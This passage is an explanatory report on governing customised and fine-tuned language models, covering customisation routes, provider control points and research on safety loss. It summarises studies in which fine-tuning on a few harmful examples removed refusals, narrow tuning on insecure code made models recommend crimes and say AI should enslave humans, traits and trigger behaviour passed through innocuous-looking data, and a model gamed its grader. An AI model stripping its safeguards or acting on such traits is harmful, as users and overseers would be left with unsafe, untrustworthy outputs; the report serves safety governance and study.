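# Governing customised and fine-tuned language models beyond output filtering

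## How language models are customised and where controls apply

A customised language model is a general-purpose model that a company or person has adapted for a specific purpose, such as sorting insurance claims or answering customers. The adaptation may be as simple as a page of written instructions, or it may involve further training that alters the model itself. Either kind of change can affect how safely the model behaves, so the developer's safety tests before release are not enough to show that the customised version is safe. Governing customised models therefore means deciding who may change a model and with what data, who tests the result, and who is responsible for it. Filters that check the model's output are one part of that work.

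A language model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training sets, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. The procedure takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. Software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Nobody writes the weights by hand. During training a computer compares the model's prediction with the text it should have produced, expresses the gap as a single number, the loss *L*, and shifts every weight *w* a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

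*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* changes, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a base model with far fewer examples. Here "base model" means the model as its developer released it, which is how cloud providers generally use the term, although researchers also use it for a model that has had only its first stage of training. Fine-tuning also usually takes smaller steps. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* suggests trying learning rates between 2% and 20% of the original rate.

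Two kinds of safeguard are relevant here, refusal training and content filters. In refusal training, the developer trains the model before release on harmful requests paired with answers that decline them, until the model is likely to decline such requests. This behaviour is stored in the model's weights, which fine-tuning changes, so later training can weaken it. A content filter is a separate classifier that reads the user's prompt, the model's output or both, and blocks text that it scores as harmful. Microsoft now calls its filters guardrails. Providers apply a default filter unless the customer changes the settings, and fine-tuning the model does not change the filter.

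### The routes, from lightest to deepest

Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, classify 48 ways of adapting an existing model, partly by what each one changes and how long the change lasts. Written instructions and added documents share a category because both alter only what the model reads. Fine-tuning belongs to another because it updates the model's parameters, or weights. The taxonomy excludes output filters because they constrain a model's output without modifying the model, though Afdideh and colleagues add that regulators may still care about them.

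Suppose a clinic wants a model to draft replies to the few hundred messages it receives from patients each day. It would probably start with written instructions, which its software places ahead of every patient's message. These might tell the model to use plain language, never change a dose, and tell anyone with chest pain to call an ambulance. The clinic can also include a few example replies for the model to imitate, and it can undo any of these changes by deleting the text. OpenAI's *Model optimization* advises developers that instructions and examples like these may be all they need.

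Instructions cannot supply facts that the model never learned, such as the clinic's opening hours or its rules on repeat prescriptions, so the clinic adds documents that contain them. A search program finds the passages relevant to a patient's question and pastes them into the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The weights still do not change, and a corrected leaflet takes effect with the next message.

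In hosted fine-tuning, the clinic uploads training data, the provider trains a copy of the model on its own servers, and the clinic uses that copy without receiving the weights. Its three forms differ in what the clinic has to supply.

Supervised fine-tuning, the most common method, trains a model on example answers. In a training file for a medical assistant, for instance, each line holds a patient's message and the reply that a good nurse would send, and training makes similar replies more probable. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100, while Microsoft considers 10 too few to have a noticeable effect and recommends hundreds or thousands. Part of the method's commercial appeal is lower cost, because a model that has learned the house style no longer needs a long prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning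 API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) reports that the job site Indeed cut the length of its prompts by 80% this way and went from under one million messages a month to about 20 million.

In preference fine-tuning, the clinic supplies two replies to each patient message, one it prefers and one it rejects, and training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Microsoft recommends the method for qualities that are easier to compare than to define, such as tone or helpfulness.

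Reinforcement fine-tuning, or training by reward, works without example replies. The model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training reinforces whatever led to the higher scores. In the data format that Microsoft (2026) describes, each row ends with the user's question, and a separate field holds a reference answer for the grader. The clinic might use this to teach the model to label messages "urgent", "today" or "routine", with a grader that checks for an exact match. Graders can also be short programs, outside web services or other language models. Microsoft warns that a model may learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task, so that scores rise while the answers get visibly worse. A supervised training file shows the behaviour the customer wants, but in a reward-based job much of that information is in the grader, so oversight that checks only the data file would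 miss it.

All three forms change some or all of a model's weights. Microsoft's service uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA instead trains two thin grids, for instance 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. Together, the two grids contain about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the total. Couch (2026) explains in *You probably don't want to fine-tune* that a full fine-tune can learn harder tasks but is also more prone to losing general abilities. A LoRA correction's small size reduces the computing needed, but the correction can still change the model's behaviour substantially.

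The deepest customisation starts with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The clinic copies the weights to its own machines and trains them there by any of these methods, perhaps because it does not want patients' messages to leave the building. It also decides whether to run any filter around the model and can remove safeguards that came with it.

| Route | What the customer changes | What the provider can still see |
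|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | The text ahead of each message | Instructions, messages and answers |
| Added documents | The passages in the prompt | Those passages, messages and answers, but not necessarily the rest of the document library |
| Hosted fine-tuning on example answers | The weights | The training file, the tuned model and its later use |
| Hosted fine-tuning on preferred and rejected answers | The weights | The same, including the rejected answers |
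| Hosted fine-tuning by reward | The weights | Questions, reference answers, scores and later use; the scoring rule too, unless it runs on an outside service |
| Fine-tuning of downloaded weights | The weights and all the software around them | Nothing after the download |

The right-hand column describes what passes through the provider's machines. The contract determines whether the provider may read or keep it, and a clinic would normally insist on strict terms.

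Some services fall between the last two routes. Crusoe, a cloud company, trains open-weight models for customers on its own servers. According to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development*, the customer picks a model, uploads a data set and gets the tuned weights back as a file that can run anywhere. Crusoe can check the data and test the model before handing it over. Afterwards, it can see how the model is used only if the customer keeps running it on Crusoe's machines.

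### Seven control points

Suppose the clinic chooses hosted fine-tuning, with 600 past replies by its nurses as training data. There are then seven points at which someone can catch a problem before a patient reads an answer.

The first is customer approval. The provider decides whether the clinic may fine-tune and which models it may use. Some options are open to any paying account, but others are restricted. In June 2026, for example, Microsoft offered reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 by invitation only. The clinic must also decide which of its staff may train and deploy models. On Microsoft's platform, an ordinary user may train a model but only someone with the owner role may deploy it, so a receptionist with ordinary access cannot release a new model to patients alone.

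The next step is to check the data. The nurses' replies may include patients' names, advice that is now out of date, or a pattern of reassuring people who should have come in. The automatic validation that Microsoft describes for uploaded files covers their format, text encoding and size, with a limit of 512 MB. A file can pass this validation and still contain forty replies that tell patients to double a missed dose. To catch such replies, someone has to check what the examples say and what a model is likely to learn from them.

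Training offers a few controls, mostly over which version of the model is used. Each full pass through the data produces a checkpoint, a complete working copy of the model, and both OpenAI and Microsoft keep the last three. The clinic may prefer an earlier copy if the final one has begun memorising the nurses' replies word for word. Any safety test therefore has to cover the copy that is deployed, which may not be the last one. Microsoft also lets customers pause a training job, but the paused copy can be deployed only after safety evaluations finish.

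After training, OpenAI evaluates each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including violence, hate, instructions for self-harm and advice that breaks its policies. Each category has a pass mark, and OpenAI blocks deployment if too many examples fail. It also tells customers to run their own evaluations. The clinic has good reason to do so, because a model could pass all 13 categories and still rank a suspected stroke as routine. The clinic would want to hold back some real messages from the training data, including emergencies, and compare the tuned model's replies to them with the base model's.

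At deployment, someone approves the model for use and decides how it will be used. The cautious choice for a clinic is to have the model write drafts that a nurse reads before sending. Microsoft also offers automatic deployment, which puts the model into service as soon as training succeeds. This saves time but removes the step where a person would have reviewed the clinic's own test results. A second hazard is changing the system message, the standing instruction that precedes each conversation. Microsoft says it must match the one in the training data, or the model might not perform as expected. A clinic that rewrites the message after testing is therefore using an untested configuration.

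While the model is in use, the content filter checks the patient's message and the draft reply and blocks what it scores as harmful. A general-purpose classifier may not recognise a wrong dose in a polite sentence as harmful. A patient's message about wanting to die resembles harmful content, but it is the message the clinic most needs to deal with. The clinic will therefore have to adjust the filter's settings or send blocked messages straight to a nurse.

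The last point is monitoring, which covers use over weeks rather than single messages. The provider looks for customers who break its rules, such as someone using the clinic's account for a purpose the clinic never declared. The clinic watches for complaints, drafts that nurses keep having to correct, and new medicines missing from the training data. If it retrains the model in response, it can start from its current version, since Microsoft accepts a fine-tuned OpenAI model as the starting point for another round. The sequence then begins again at the data check, and the earlier test results no longer apply to the model in use.

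If the clinic had only written instructions and added documents, without training the model, the provider's refusal training would still be in place as released. If it had downloaded an open-weight model, the clinic would be responsible for every step after the download, and nobody outside the clinic would be in a position to notice if it missed one.

### Who offers fine-tuning in late 2026

The clinic could not start this project at OpenAI today. OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning in August 2023, and by April 2024 thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models on it. At that point OpenAI expected "the vast majority of organizations" to develop customised models in the future. Two years later it began to close the service, in steps that OpenAI sets out in its schedule of retirements:

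- On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run fine-tuning before.
- On 2 July 2026 it cut off organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027 the remaining customers lose the ability to start new jobs.

Existing fine-tuned models keep working after that, but only until their base models shut down. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" version of each shut down on 14 January 2027, so a customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will have about a week to use the resulting model. OpenAI says it may sell dedicated capacity for longer in some cases.

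OpenAI's public notices of the closure give no reason. In an email to developers, quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, the company said that newer base models follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting has become cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". NeuralTrust's *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?* reproduces the wording. OpenAI does not mention safety in the quoted text. The closure removes a powerful way for customers to change models, but OpenAI has explained it as a response to falling demand, so it would be wrong to count it as a safety measure.

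Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, plans to support fine-tuning for longer than OpenAI. In May 2026 it listed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions as open to fine-tuning, along with the reasoning model o4-mini and four open-weight models: Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's company blog, davevoutila (2026) promised existing customers that they could keep training GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026 and keep using the results until 31 March 2027. For GPT-4.1, training ends when the base model retires, which as of June Microsoft had scheduled for 14 October 2026, and customers can use their tuned models for another year. On those dates, a GPT-4.1 model tuned at Microsoft could run until October 2027, nine months after the equivalent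 OpenAI model is shut down.

Microsoft has also begun to offer its own models for customisation. The Decoder reported from the company's Build 2026 conference that developers can fine-tune the weights of its MAI models, and that a new service, Frontier Tuning, trains them by reinforcement learning. The early results come from Microsoft's promotional page and should be treated with caution. According to that page, one customer tuned a coding model on its own history of corrections, then tested it on cases where the leading models' fixes had needed human rework. The tuned model produced usable fixes for 44% of them, at less than a tenth of the cost. If similar results hold up elsewhere, improvements in general models alone will not end demand for fine-tuning.

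Sawers wrote in May 2026 that, among the other large clouds, Google still offered managed fine-tuning of its Gemini models through Vertex AI, and Amazon offered it for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. A growing number of other companies tune open-weight models. Crusoe, for example, lists Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma and gpt-oss among the models it tunes, and advertises customers' ownership of the tuned weights as a reason to choose it over a closed provider.

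An organisation that OpenAI has turned away can go back to prompting, move to another provider that keeps the weights, or customise an open-weight model and keep the resulting weights. No source gives the number of customers who have chosen each option. Sawers quotes a partial account from Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems. According to Voss, most firms now put their effort into prompts, tools and tests around the model, while a small number with specialist teams and their own hardware train models more than ever. Firms in the smaller group carry out most of the seven steps themselves.

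## What fine-tuning does to a model's safety behaviour

Some people deliberately fine-tune a model on harmful answers to remove its refusals. Others weaken the refusals by accident while using harmless data to train the model for a task such as sorting messages or writing in a house style. Sometimes a fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests but picks up new harmful behaviour that has little to do with its training task. As far as anyone understands, these outcomes have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

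### Why a narrow task can weaken refusals

Take the clinic with its 600 replies by nurses. Each training example has a standing instruction *s*, a patient's message *u* and a nurse's reply *a*. Supervised fine-tuning looks for the change in the weights, Δ*w*, that makes this total as small as possible:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*a* | *s*, *u*; *w* + Δ*w*)

Here *p* is the probability that the changed model gives to the nurse's reply. A word fragment with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, and one at 0.9 adds only 0.11, so training raises the probabilities of the nurses' words. The total covers only those replies, so two versions of the model that predict them equally well get the same score, even if one refuses to help forge a prescription and the other helps.

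Now let *R* be a second loss that is low when the model refuses what it should and high when it does not. Nobody calculates *R* during the clinic's training job, but each small training step still changes it, by roughly

Δ*R* ≈ −η (∇*R* · ∇*L*)

∇*L* and ∇*R* list how fast each loss changes with each weight, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the task relies on weights that do not affect refusals, the product is zero and refusals stay the same. If the two losses pull shared weights in opposite directions, the product is negative, so *R* rises and refusals weaken. Training does not minimise *R*, so nothing in the procedure corrects this rise.

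The argument so far is only calculus. The hypothesis is that ordinary tasks share weights with refusals and pull against them. One reason to think so is that Arditi and colleagues could manipulate a model's refusals through a single direction in its activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. A behaviour that depends on something so compact would be easy to disturb. This makes the shared-weights step plausible, but it doesn't show that a clinic's training job disturbs that direction.

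Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, offer two possible explanations for accidental loss of safety behaviour. One is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier skills when they train on something else. The other is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. If every example shows the assistant doing what the user asks, the model may become more inclined to do whatever anyone asks. Forgetting would be a danger with almost any data, whereas the tension would be worst with data full of eager compliance. Their experiments do not settle the matter, but larger learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples behind each update) generally did more damage, as one would expect if refusals weaken as the weights change. More passes through the data did not reliably increase the damage, and Qi and colleagues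 suspect this is because an overtrained model also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

### Removing safeguards on purpose

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues published the experiments that made this problem widely known. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, and used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. To measure safety, they wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the "harmfulness rate" was the share of answers that received a 5.

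Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Ten examples raised Llama-2's rate from 0.3% to 50.0%, and a hundred raised it to 80.0%. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had become less likely to refuse harmful requests in general and had not just memorised the training answers. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had made only fairly superficial changes to these models. They also showed that training data can have this effect without looking harmful, which limits what screening can catch.

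These figures are out of date. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publication, and OpenAI now tests tuned models and blocks those that fail. But later work gives no reason to think that newer models are immune. Betley and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4o and other models included, for comparison, models tuned to stop refusing, and these complied with harmful requests. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of attacks under uniform conditions and found that success varied greatly between models and did not rise or fall steadily with size. Some techniques that had worked on earlier models were much less effective on modern open-weight ones. A customer can therefore infer little about one model's vulnerability from a figure for another.

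Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) explained what this meant for regulators in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a policy brief for Stanford's Institute on Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Much of the debate at the time was about whether developers should release model weights at all. They argued that a closed model with a fine-tuning service is much closer in risk to an open-weight model than that debate assumed, because customers can cheaply remove the safeguards of either. They also claimed that fine-tuning "does not add new undesirable behaviors" and only uncovers existing ones. That was a fair reading of the ten-example experiments, but findings over the next two years contradicted it.

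### Losing safeguards by accident

For legitimate businesses, the more troubling half of the 2023 paper covers fine-tuning with no harmful intent. Qi and colleagues trained the same two models on three popular public data sets. Alpaca and Dolly are general collections of instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains conversations about images. They made one pass through each data set and used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2.

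| Training data | Model | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Alpaca | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each data set came with its own system message. All five rates rose, though none came near 88.8%. In both models and with every data set, safety fell more on requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other topics. Qi and colleagues suggest that the developers' safety training may have covered those topics less thoroughly, or that the models' original training data was unbalanced.

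It is unclear how far these results apply to the clinic, because Alpaca and Dolly teach a model to follow instructions of every sort, while a file of nurses' replies about repeat prescriptions teaches something much narrower. The clinic's model may lose less safety than the table suggests if most of the loss comes from the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, but perhaps not if it comes from forgetting. The percentages are also from 2023 models, so they are a poor guide to the size of the loss in a current one.

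The basic finding has held up on later models, however. Li and colleagues report from their own tests that fine-tuning on purely harmless examples can still compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models, which have already been trained to follow instructions. They count it as part of the same problem that a tuned model may start to refuse harmless requests. A clinic's model that declines to discuss paracetamol overdose with a frightened parent has become less safe, whatever its score on a list of harmful requests.

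### Harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the task

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that GPT-4o began to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming after being fine-tuned on code with security holes. They called this effect emergent misalignment. In the field, "misalignment" means behaviour that goes against what a model's developers and users intend. Their 2026 article in *Nature* gives the fuller account.

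The training set held 6,000 synthetic requests for coding help, each answered with vulnerable code and no comment or warning. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on requests it had not seen. The researchers then asked it ordinary, open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or what someone who felt bored might try. They used GPT-4o to rate the harm in each answer and screen out incoherent ones. The tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers recommended crimes, and others said that AI should enslave humans. When the researchers tuned GPT-4.1 instead, the rate was about 50%.

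Comparison models helped narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so training on code was not enough to cause it. Training on the same insecure code did not produce it either when the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers. On their account, training a model to insert vulnerabilities without telling the user makes it more like the kind of person who would do that, and not only when it writes code.

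The models tuned to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but did not show the broad misalignment of the insecure-code models. The insecure-code models mostly still refused explicit harmful requests but gave harmful answers to innocent ones, so they could score well on a safety evaluation made up only of harmful requests. The finding also contradicts the Stanford brief's claim that fine-tuning only removes a guardrail.

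Other groups have since reproduced the effect with different data and models. Betley and colleagues describe work by Turner and colleagues, who trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations for extreme sports, and saw misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They used Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Larger models were generally more affected, except in the Gemma family. Betley's group also found a stronger effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. This is a concern for customers because OpenAI and Microsoft continued to tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in 2026. The effect also appears in a model that has had only its first stage of training, so safety training cannot be solely responsible.

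Researchers have some good leads on what happens inside the model, but no settled explanation. Several groups have found directions in the activations that strengthen during this kind of training. Wang and colleagues identified what they call a "toxic persona" feature, which strengthens when a model is trained on insecure code and then becomes active on questions unrelated to code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that they shifted in similar ways on the training prompts and the unrelated test questions. This fits the idea that both kinds of prompt rely on the same internal features.

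Stopping fine-tuning early may not be a good way to avoid broad misbehaviour, because the misbehaviour can appear before the model has finished learning the narrow task. Betley's group tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, every ten training steps. Models trained on secure and insecure code began to score differently on the alignment measures after about 40 steps, but the insecure-code models were still improving at their task after that, so stopping early would have meant losing some task performance. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules and did not find a strong run that fitted the training data equally well and had better broad behaviour.

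One bad batch of examples will not necessarily make a clinic's assistant broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues mixed harmful and harmless examples and found that insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the data before emergent misalignment appeared. Forty dangerous replies among the clinic's 600 would be under 7%. The threshold for insecure code may not apply to medical data, however, and forty wrong doses could do a lot of harm even without broader misalignment, by teaching the model to repeat them. Most of the experiments also used at least partly synthetic data. When Wang's group trained a model on incorrect answers written by people, it became broadly misaligned but also incoherent, which a customer would probably notice. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that answers to their test questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

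### Harm by leaving something out

The clinic's worst failure might contain no offensive words, such as a reply that kindly suggests rest to a patient who describes chest pain. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) measured a failure of this kind in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*. Following Turner's set-up, they used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small open-weight model, on deliberately bad medical advice. In one training example, a person has shortness of breath and chest pressure spreading to the jaw, and the answer is to relax and wait a few more days.

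They then gave the original and tuned models 93 prompts that described urgent situations and counted how often each recommended immediate medical help. The rate fell from 29.0% (27 prompts) to 10.8% (10 prompts). Repeating the fine-tuning with different random starting conditions gave rates between 8.6% and 10.8%, so the drop did not depend on a single run. In the same experiment on the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate fell more steeply, from 46.2% to 2.2%.

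The bad advice caused the decline, rather than fine-tuning itself, so these numbers are not proof that ordinary medical fine-tuning makes models dangerous. Ciaperoni and colleagues also trained a copy of the small model on correct medical advice with the same LoRA configuration, and it recommended urgent help in 36.6% of urgent cases, compared with 29.0% for the untouched model. The rise was not statistically significant, and the plausible range ran from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 18. The scoring was also crude, because a program searched the answers for phrases that signal urgency and could have missed recommendations worded unusually. The untouched model failed to recommend urgent help in 71% of urgent cases, so it was already unsuitable for clinics to use for this purpose.

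A smaller finding from the Llama experiment involves harmless training data. Adding the words "but it's probably something serious" to the prompts made the original model recommend urgent care significantly more often. A copy tuned on creative writing recommended it at about the same rate as the original on the plain prompts, 48.4%, but the added words no longer had a significant effect. This is weak evidence, since the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap. If the loss is real, training on creative writing made the model less responsive to a patient's alarm, and testing it only on the plain prompts would not have revealed the change.

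Refusal training is no protection in cases like these. The patient has asked a perfectly proper question, and the model ought to answer it.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Customers often use one model to write training examples for another, because this is faster and cheaper than asking experts such as nurses to write them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that a model can pick up traits of the model that wrote its training examples, even when the examples show no sign of those traits. They call this subliminal learning, and their work first circulated in 2025.

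In the simplest experiment, the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a properly formatted list, kept 10,000 examples, and used them to fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same GPT-4.1 nano model. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction had no comparable effect.

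Harmful traits transferred too. When the teacher was GPT-4.1 trained on the insecure code, the student gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, even though Cloud and colleagues had removed 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666, from the training data. Students of well-behaved teachers gave such answers less than 1% of the time. Cloud and colleagues repeated the test with worked solutions to school mathematics problems, discarding every wrong answer and everything a judging model flagged as suspicious, which together made up 56% of the misaligned teacher's output. The student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

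Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights and the teacher's training moves it by a small amount Δ*w*_T. Its outputs on any input then shift by about *J*Δ*w*_T, where *J* is the table of rates at which the outputs change with the weights. If the student takes one small step of size α towards copying those outputs, and squared error measures the gap, it moves by

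Δ*w*_S = α *J*ᵀ*J* Δ*w*_T

The dot product of the two movements, Δ*w*_S · Δ*w*_T, equals α‖*J*Δ*w*_T‖², which can't be negative because α is positive. Whatever the inputs are about, the student therefore moves towards the teacher or, in a rare special case, at right angles to the teacher's own movement. The argument requires both models to have the same *J*, so they must start from the same weights. It covers only one tiny step, and real fine-tuning takes many, so the experiments are still needed to show that the effect persists in practice.

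The results support fairly well the condition that teacher and student start from the same weights. Traits passed between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share a starting point, but did not pass reliably between other pairs of different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a more recent result by Draganov and colleagues, in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. Choosing a teacher from another family therefore reduces the risk but may not remove it.

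Replications have confirmed the effect, but its strength varies between models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found it strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and essentially absent in Ministral. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends it from simple preferences to more complex behaviour, including hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, although the student always fell short of its teacher. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) credits Schrodi and colleagues with the proposal that a small number of "divergence tokens" transmit the trait. These are the points in a text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different words or digits. Hiding them from the student mostly stopped the transfer.

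*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) takes a more sceptical position, as its title suggests. It focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the original GPT results hard to explain from outside. Even if the title is right, customers would still have reason for concern, because Microsoft's service uses LoRA.

The clinic would be at risk if it generated examples with an earlier tuned version that had gone wrong in some unnoticed way, then trained a fresh copy of the same base model on them. An ordinary GPT-4.1 has no hostile tendency to pass on. A nurse could read every example and find nothing to object to, so the clinic would need to know which model wrote them and what had happened to that model beforehand.

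### When fine-tuning leaves safety intact

The comparison models in these studies are also evidence that fine-tuning can be harmless, at least on the measures the researchers used. Training on secure code did not cause broad misalignment, and training on correct medical advice did not reduce recommendations of urgent care. In both cases the examples showed an assistant doing its job properly. The insecure code written for teaching is perhaps more instructive, because the answers were just as flawed, yet honestly explaining the purpose in the request was enough to prevent broad misalignment.

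Decent data did not save the models that Qi and colleagues trained on Alpaca and Dolly, however, so a customer who wants to keep refusals has reason to train for them. The simplest way is to mix safety examples, like those in the developer's refusal training, into the task data. In the terms used above, this adds *R* to the total that training minimises. Bianchi and colleagues had tried it on the first Llama model, which had no safety training to begin with, and made it safer. Qi and colleagues tried it on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had refusals to lose:

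| Training data | No safety examples | With safety examples | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 23.0% (100 added) | 1.8% |
| Alpaca | 31.8% | 19.7% (500 added) | 5.5% |

Mixing in safety examples helped in both cases but did not restore the original level of safety. With Alpaca, it undid a little under half of the damage, and doubling the safety examples to 1,000 brought no further gain, with the rate at 22.1%. Qi and colleagues point out that the original model had learned its refusals through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a more elaborate process than copying a few hundred sample refusals. Whether fine-tuning makes a model safer or less safe therefore depends partly on its earlier safety training, since a model with none can only gain from safety examples, while a well-trained one may still become less safe.

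The learning rate also affects safety, given Qi and colleagues' findings on aggressive training settings. A customer who raises it to save time or improve a task score may end up with a model that refuses fewer harmful requests.

Emergent misalignment seems easier to undo than one might fear. According to Betley and colleagues, Wang's group reduced it notably by training the affected model on a fairly small number of harmless examples, even from an unrelated subject. Two other groups reduced it substantially by suppressing the relevant activations. Ciaperoni and colleagues similarly replaced the urgent-care model's activations at one layer with the original model's, which raised the rate of urgent recommendations from 10.8% to 22.6%, still short of 29.0%. Changing activations requires access to the model's internals, so in hosted fine-tuning only the provider could do it. Cloud and colleagues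 leave open whether further training on harmless data can reverse subliminal learning.

A clinic could do the easier part of this itself by including emergencies in the training file with the replies a good nurse would send, such as "call an ambulance". Preserving general refusals is harder, because it takes a broad and well-made set of safety examples, which the clinic is unlikely to have. Henderson and colleagues observed in 2024 that most companies kept such material private, even when they released the model. They urged policymakers to encourage sharing, so that customers could restore safety measures after fine-tuning, and asked that providers at least warn customers that the original safeguards may not survive.

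## Checking the training data before fine-tuning

The effect of fine-tuning on safety depends heavily on the training examples, so problems are easiest to catch before training starts. OpenAI and Microsoft both automatically check the files their customers upload for openly harmful text. These checks reject some legitimate files and are poorly suited to finding most of the problems that harmless-looking data can cause, so customers have to do much of the vetting themselves.

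### From upload to verdict

Suppose the clinic uploads its 600 nurses' replies to Microsoft. Software confirms that the file has the right format and size. A classifier then searches the text for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, the four kinds of harmful content listed in Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. If nothing it finds exceeds a fixed severity limit, training goes ahead. Otherwise the job fails, the clinic receives a message naming the categories that exceeded the limit, and Microsoft charges nothing for the attempt.

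Customers cannot change the severity level, and Microsoft does not publish it. SkillsMP's *azure-ai-fine-tuning*, which appears to be a copy of a Microsoft guide, gives some idea of the severity scale. It recommends a tool for customers whose files fail. The tool runs each row through Microsoft's public classifier, scores it from 0 to 7 in the same four categories, and can save a copy of the file without the offending rows. A file cleaned this way could still fail if the public classifier differs from the one inside the fine-tuning service.

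Microsoft described the check when GPT-4o and GPT-4 were its most advanced models open to fine-tuning, so some details may have changed. In the April 2026 version of its transparency note, which covers models as recent as GPT-5.4, Microsoft still says it evaluates both the training data and the tuned model, against thresholds that customers cannot modify. The check may also now cover more than the original four categories. According to the SkillsMP guide, Microsoft's moderation can reject reinforcement fine-tuning data that asks the model to show its reasoning step by step, because the request resembles an attempt to extract the model's private reasoning, although a mathematics teacher might ask students for the same thing.

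The evaluation runs in a private workspace in the customer's region, and Microsoft does not store the training data for this purpose. This suits a clinic that must protect patients' messages, but it also means Microsoft has no collection of rejected files to re-examine for mistakes. Microsoft does not give a false positive rate in its description of the check.

### How false alarms add up

A check that almost never makes a mistake on a single line can still reject most harmless files. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a harmless line with probability *p*, its mistakes on different lines are independent, and the provider rejects any file with even one flagged line. A harmless file of *N* lines passes only if the classifier gets every line right, which has probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of a false rejection is therefore

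1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

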